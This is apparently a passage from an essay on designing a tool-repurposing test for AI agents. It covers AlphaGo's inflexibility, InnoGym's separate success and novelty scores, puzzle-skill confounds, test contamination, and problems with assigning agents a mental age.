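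But AlphaGo lacks the second ability, because its model of the world covers only the standard game. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners earns extra points. Human players can usually adapt to a rule change like this, but AlphaGo can't. Halina concludes that it doesn't solve problems by insight as animals do, although it has changed how people think about Go. Human players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which may fix their ideas about where to play, but AlphaGo often plays on the second line successfully.

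An agent trained for millions of episodes in the workshop might be like AlphaGo. It could plan several steps ahead with the cord but fail when it needed something to prop a gate open. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about rigidity in many settings, but it might still find the solution by pushing in one object after another.

Two additions would help to distinguish these cases. In the first, the tube locks after one failed push, so the agent has to choose correctly the first time. An agent that sees the cord stiffen and then goes straight to the tube has probably foreseen the result. In the second, an agent that has solved the tube task gets a gate that the stiff cord could hold open. If it has learned only that cords go into tubes, it should fail. The tester can also ask for an explanation, as DiscoverPhysics does by requiring agents to describe the physics of its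 invented worlds. A prediction would be better evidence, because it can turn out wrong. The tester could ask the agent what will happen if the device stops halfway through a push, then stop the device in the simulator to check.

### Separate scores for success and novelty

The workshop's main score rewards success by one particular kind of unusual route. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score success and novelty separately on 18 engineering and scientific tasks for which people have good solutions but no proven best one. For a solution s, the two scores are:

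G(s) = V(s) − V\*

N(s) = C(s) × min D(s, h)

V(s) is how well the agent's solution performs, and V\* is the performance of the best known solution, so G is positive only if the agent's solution beats the best known one. D(s, h) is how much the agent's method differs from a known method h, and the formula uses the smallest difference. C(s) is 1 for a valid solution and 0 for an invalid one, so an original solution that breaks the rules scores zero for novelty.

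Zhang and colleagues ran three agent systems on ten of the tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model. None beat the best human result. One system, CodeAct, came within 0.008 of the record of 2.635 on a circle-packing problem, with a novelty score of 25 out of 100. On another task, CodeAct scored 83 for novelty and close to zero for performance. That solution counted as valid only because the program accepted it, so a solution that barely works can still get a high novelty score.

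Separate scores for originality and success would also suit the workshop. When a ready-made rod is available, an agent that uses the stiff cord anyway has been more original but no more successful, and a combined score would hide that. In InnoGym, GPT-5 rates how far a method departs from a collection of human solutions, so a model could score well by recalling an obscure method that the collection lacks. The workshop doesn't need a judge, and its invented material is new to the agent. However, an unexpected method can earn credit in InnoGym, whereas the workshop can only log it as "another route" for a person to examine, because its designers chose the new use in advance.

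### Puzzle skill

A critic could say that the test rewards skill at puzzles. Escape-room players learn that a strange object is probably there for a reason, and a model trained on text about such games may have learned this too. Adding more invented materials weakens this cue but can't remove it, because a bare workshop with one odd task will still look like a puzzle to the agent.

A matched puzzle would show how much this matters. Suppose the capsule is buried in one of four flowerpots, only one of which is damp, and the agent may dig in only one. It has to use the cord for its intended purpose to find the right pot. If one model beats another by as much on this puzzle as on the tube, general puzzle skill is enough to explain the gap. If the two models do equally well with the flowerpots but differ on the tube, they probably differ in their ability to repurpose tools.

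CreativityBench (Qian et al.) takes Qwen3-32B's lead over GPT-5.2 as a sign that reasoning and repurposing are separate skills, but the doubts about the answer key make this weak evidence.

### When the test becomes public

Once the test is public, developers may train models on it, deliberately or not. Drawing a new device for each episode stops a model from memorising which switch to press. But as with the blicket detector, a model could still learn the general method, which here is to hold every strange material near every device. Its unaided score would then no longer measure what it did before.

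The tester could publish a few families as examples and keep the others private, replacing them as they leak. A model that does much better on the public families than on equally difficult private ones has probably trained on material similar to the public ones. To check that the families are equally difficult, the tester could try them on people or on models released before the test. Outside researchers can't inspect private families for mistakes, so the tester should publish each one when retiring it.

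### Why a mental age doesn't fit

Half of children solve the hook task at about nine and a half, but converting an agent's score into an age could mislead, because an agent's score may not predict its other abilities as well as a child's does. Lin cites a 2024 report that GPT-4 solved tests of understanding false beliefs at the level of a six-year-old. In a related test, a slight change, putting an object on a box instead of in it, reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 97.5 per cent to zero.

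Repurposing is an especially poor basis for an age scale, because children don't simply improve at it as they get older. An agent given the larger of Defeyter and German's box experiments could match the five-year-olds when the box is full and the seven-year-olds when it is empty.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to behave like children of particular ages, from 6 to 16, on ten tasks modelled on a standard children's intelligence test. Most models kept trying to give correct answers, so their scores rose little or irregularly with the age requested. Detailed instructions helped the stronger models imitate children's language, but memory and visual reasoning remained hard to adjust. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of human-like limits on memory, attention and visual processing. Those limits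 partly explain why young children fail some tasks, so an agent with the same score as a child may have failed for a different reason.

Lin sets a stricter condition for comparing the average scores of people and models. Researchers must first show that the test measures the same thing in both, which is called measurement invariance. *HumBEL* (2023), which applied clinical language tests to models, warns against assigning a model an intellectual age and suggests reporting its percentile among people of one age instead. For the workshop, that would mean recruiting adults to play the same text version with the same 40 actions and conditions. If a model scored at the 60th percentile unaided and the 20th after a demonstration, researchers would still need to report both, because an average would hide its trouble carrying out a solution it had just seen.
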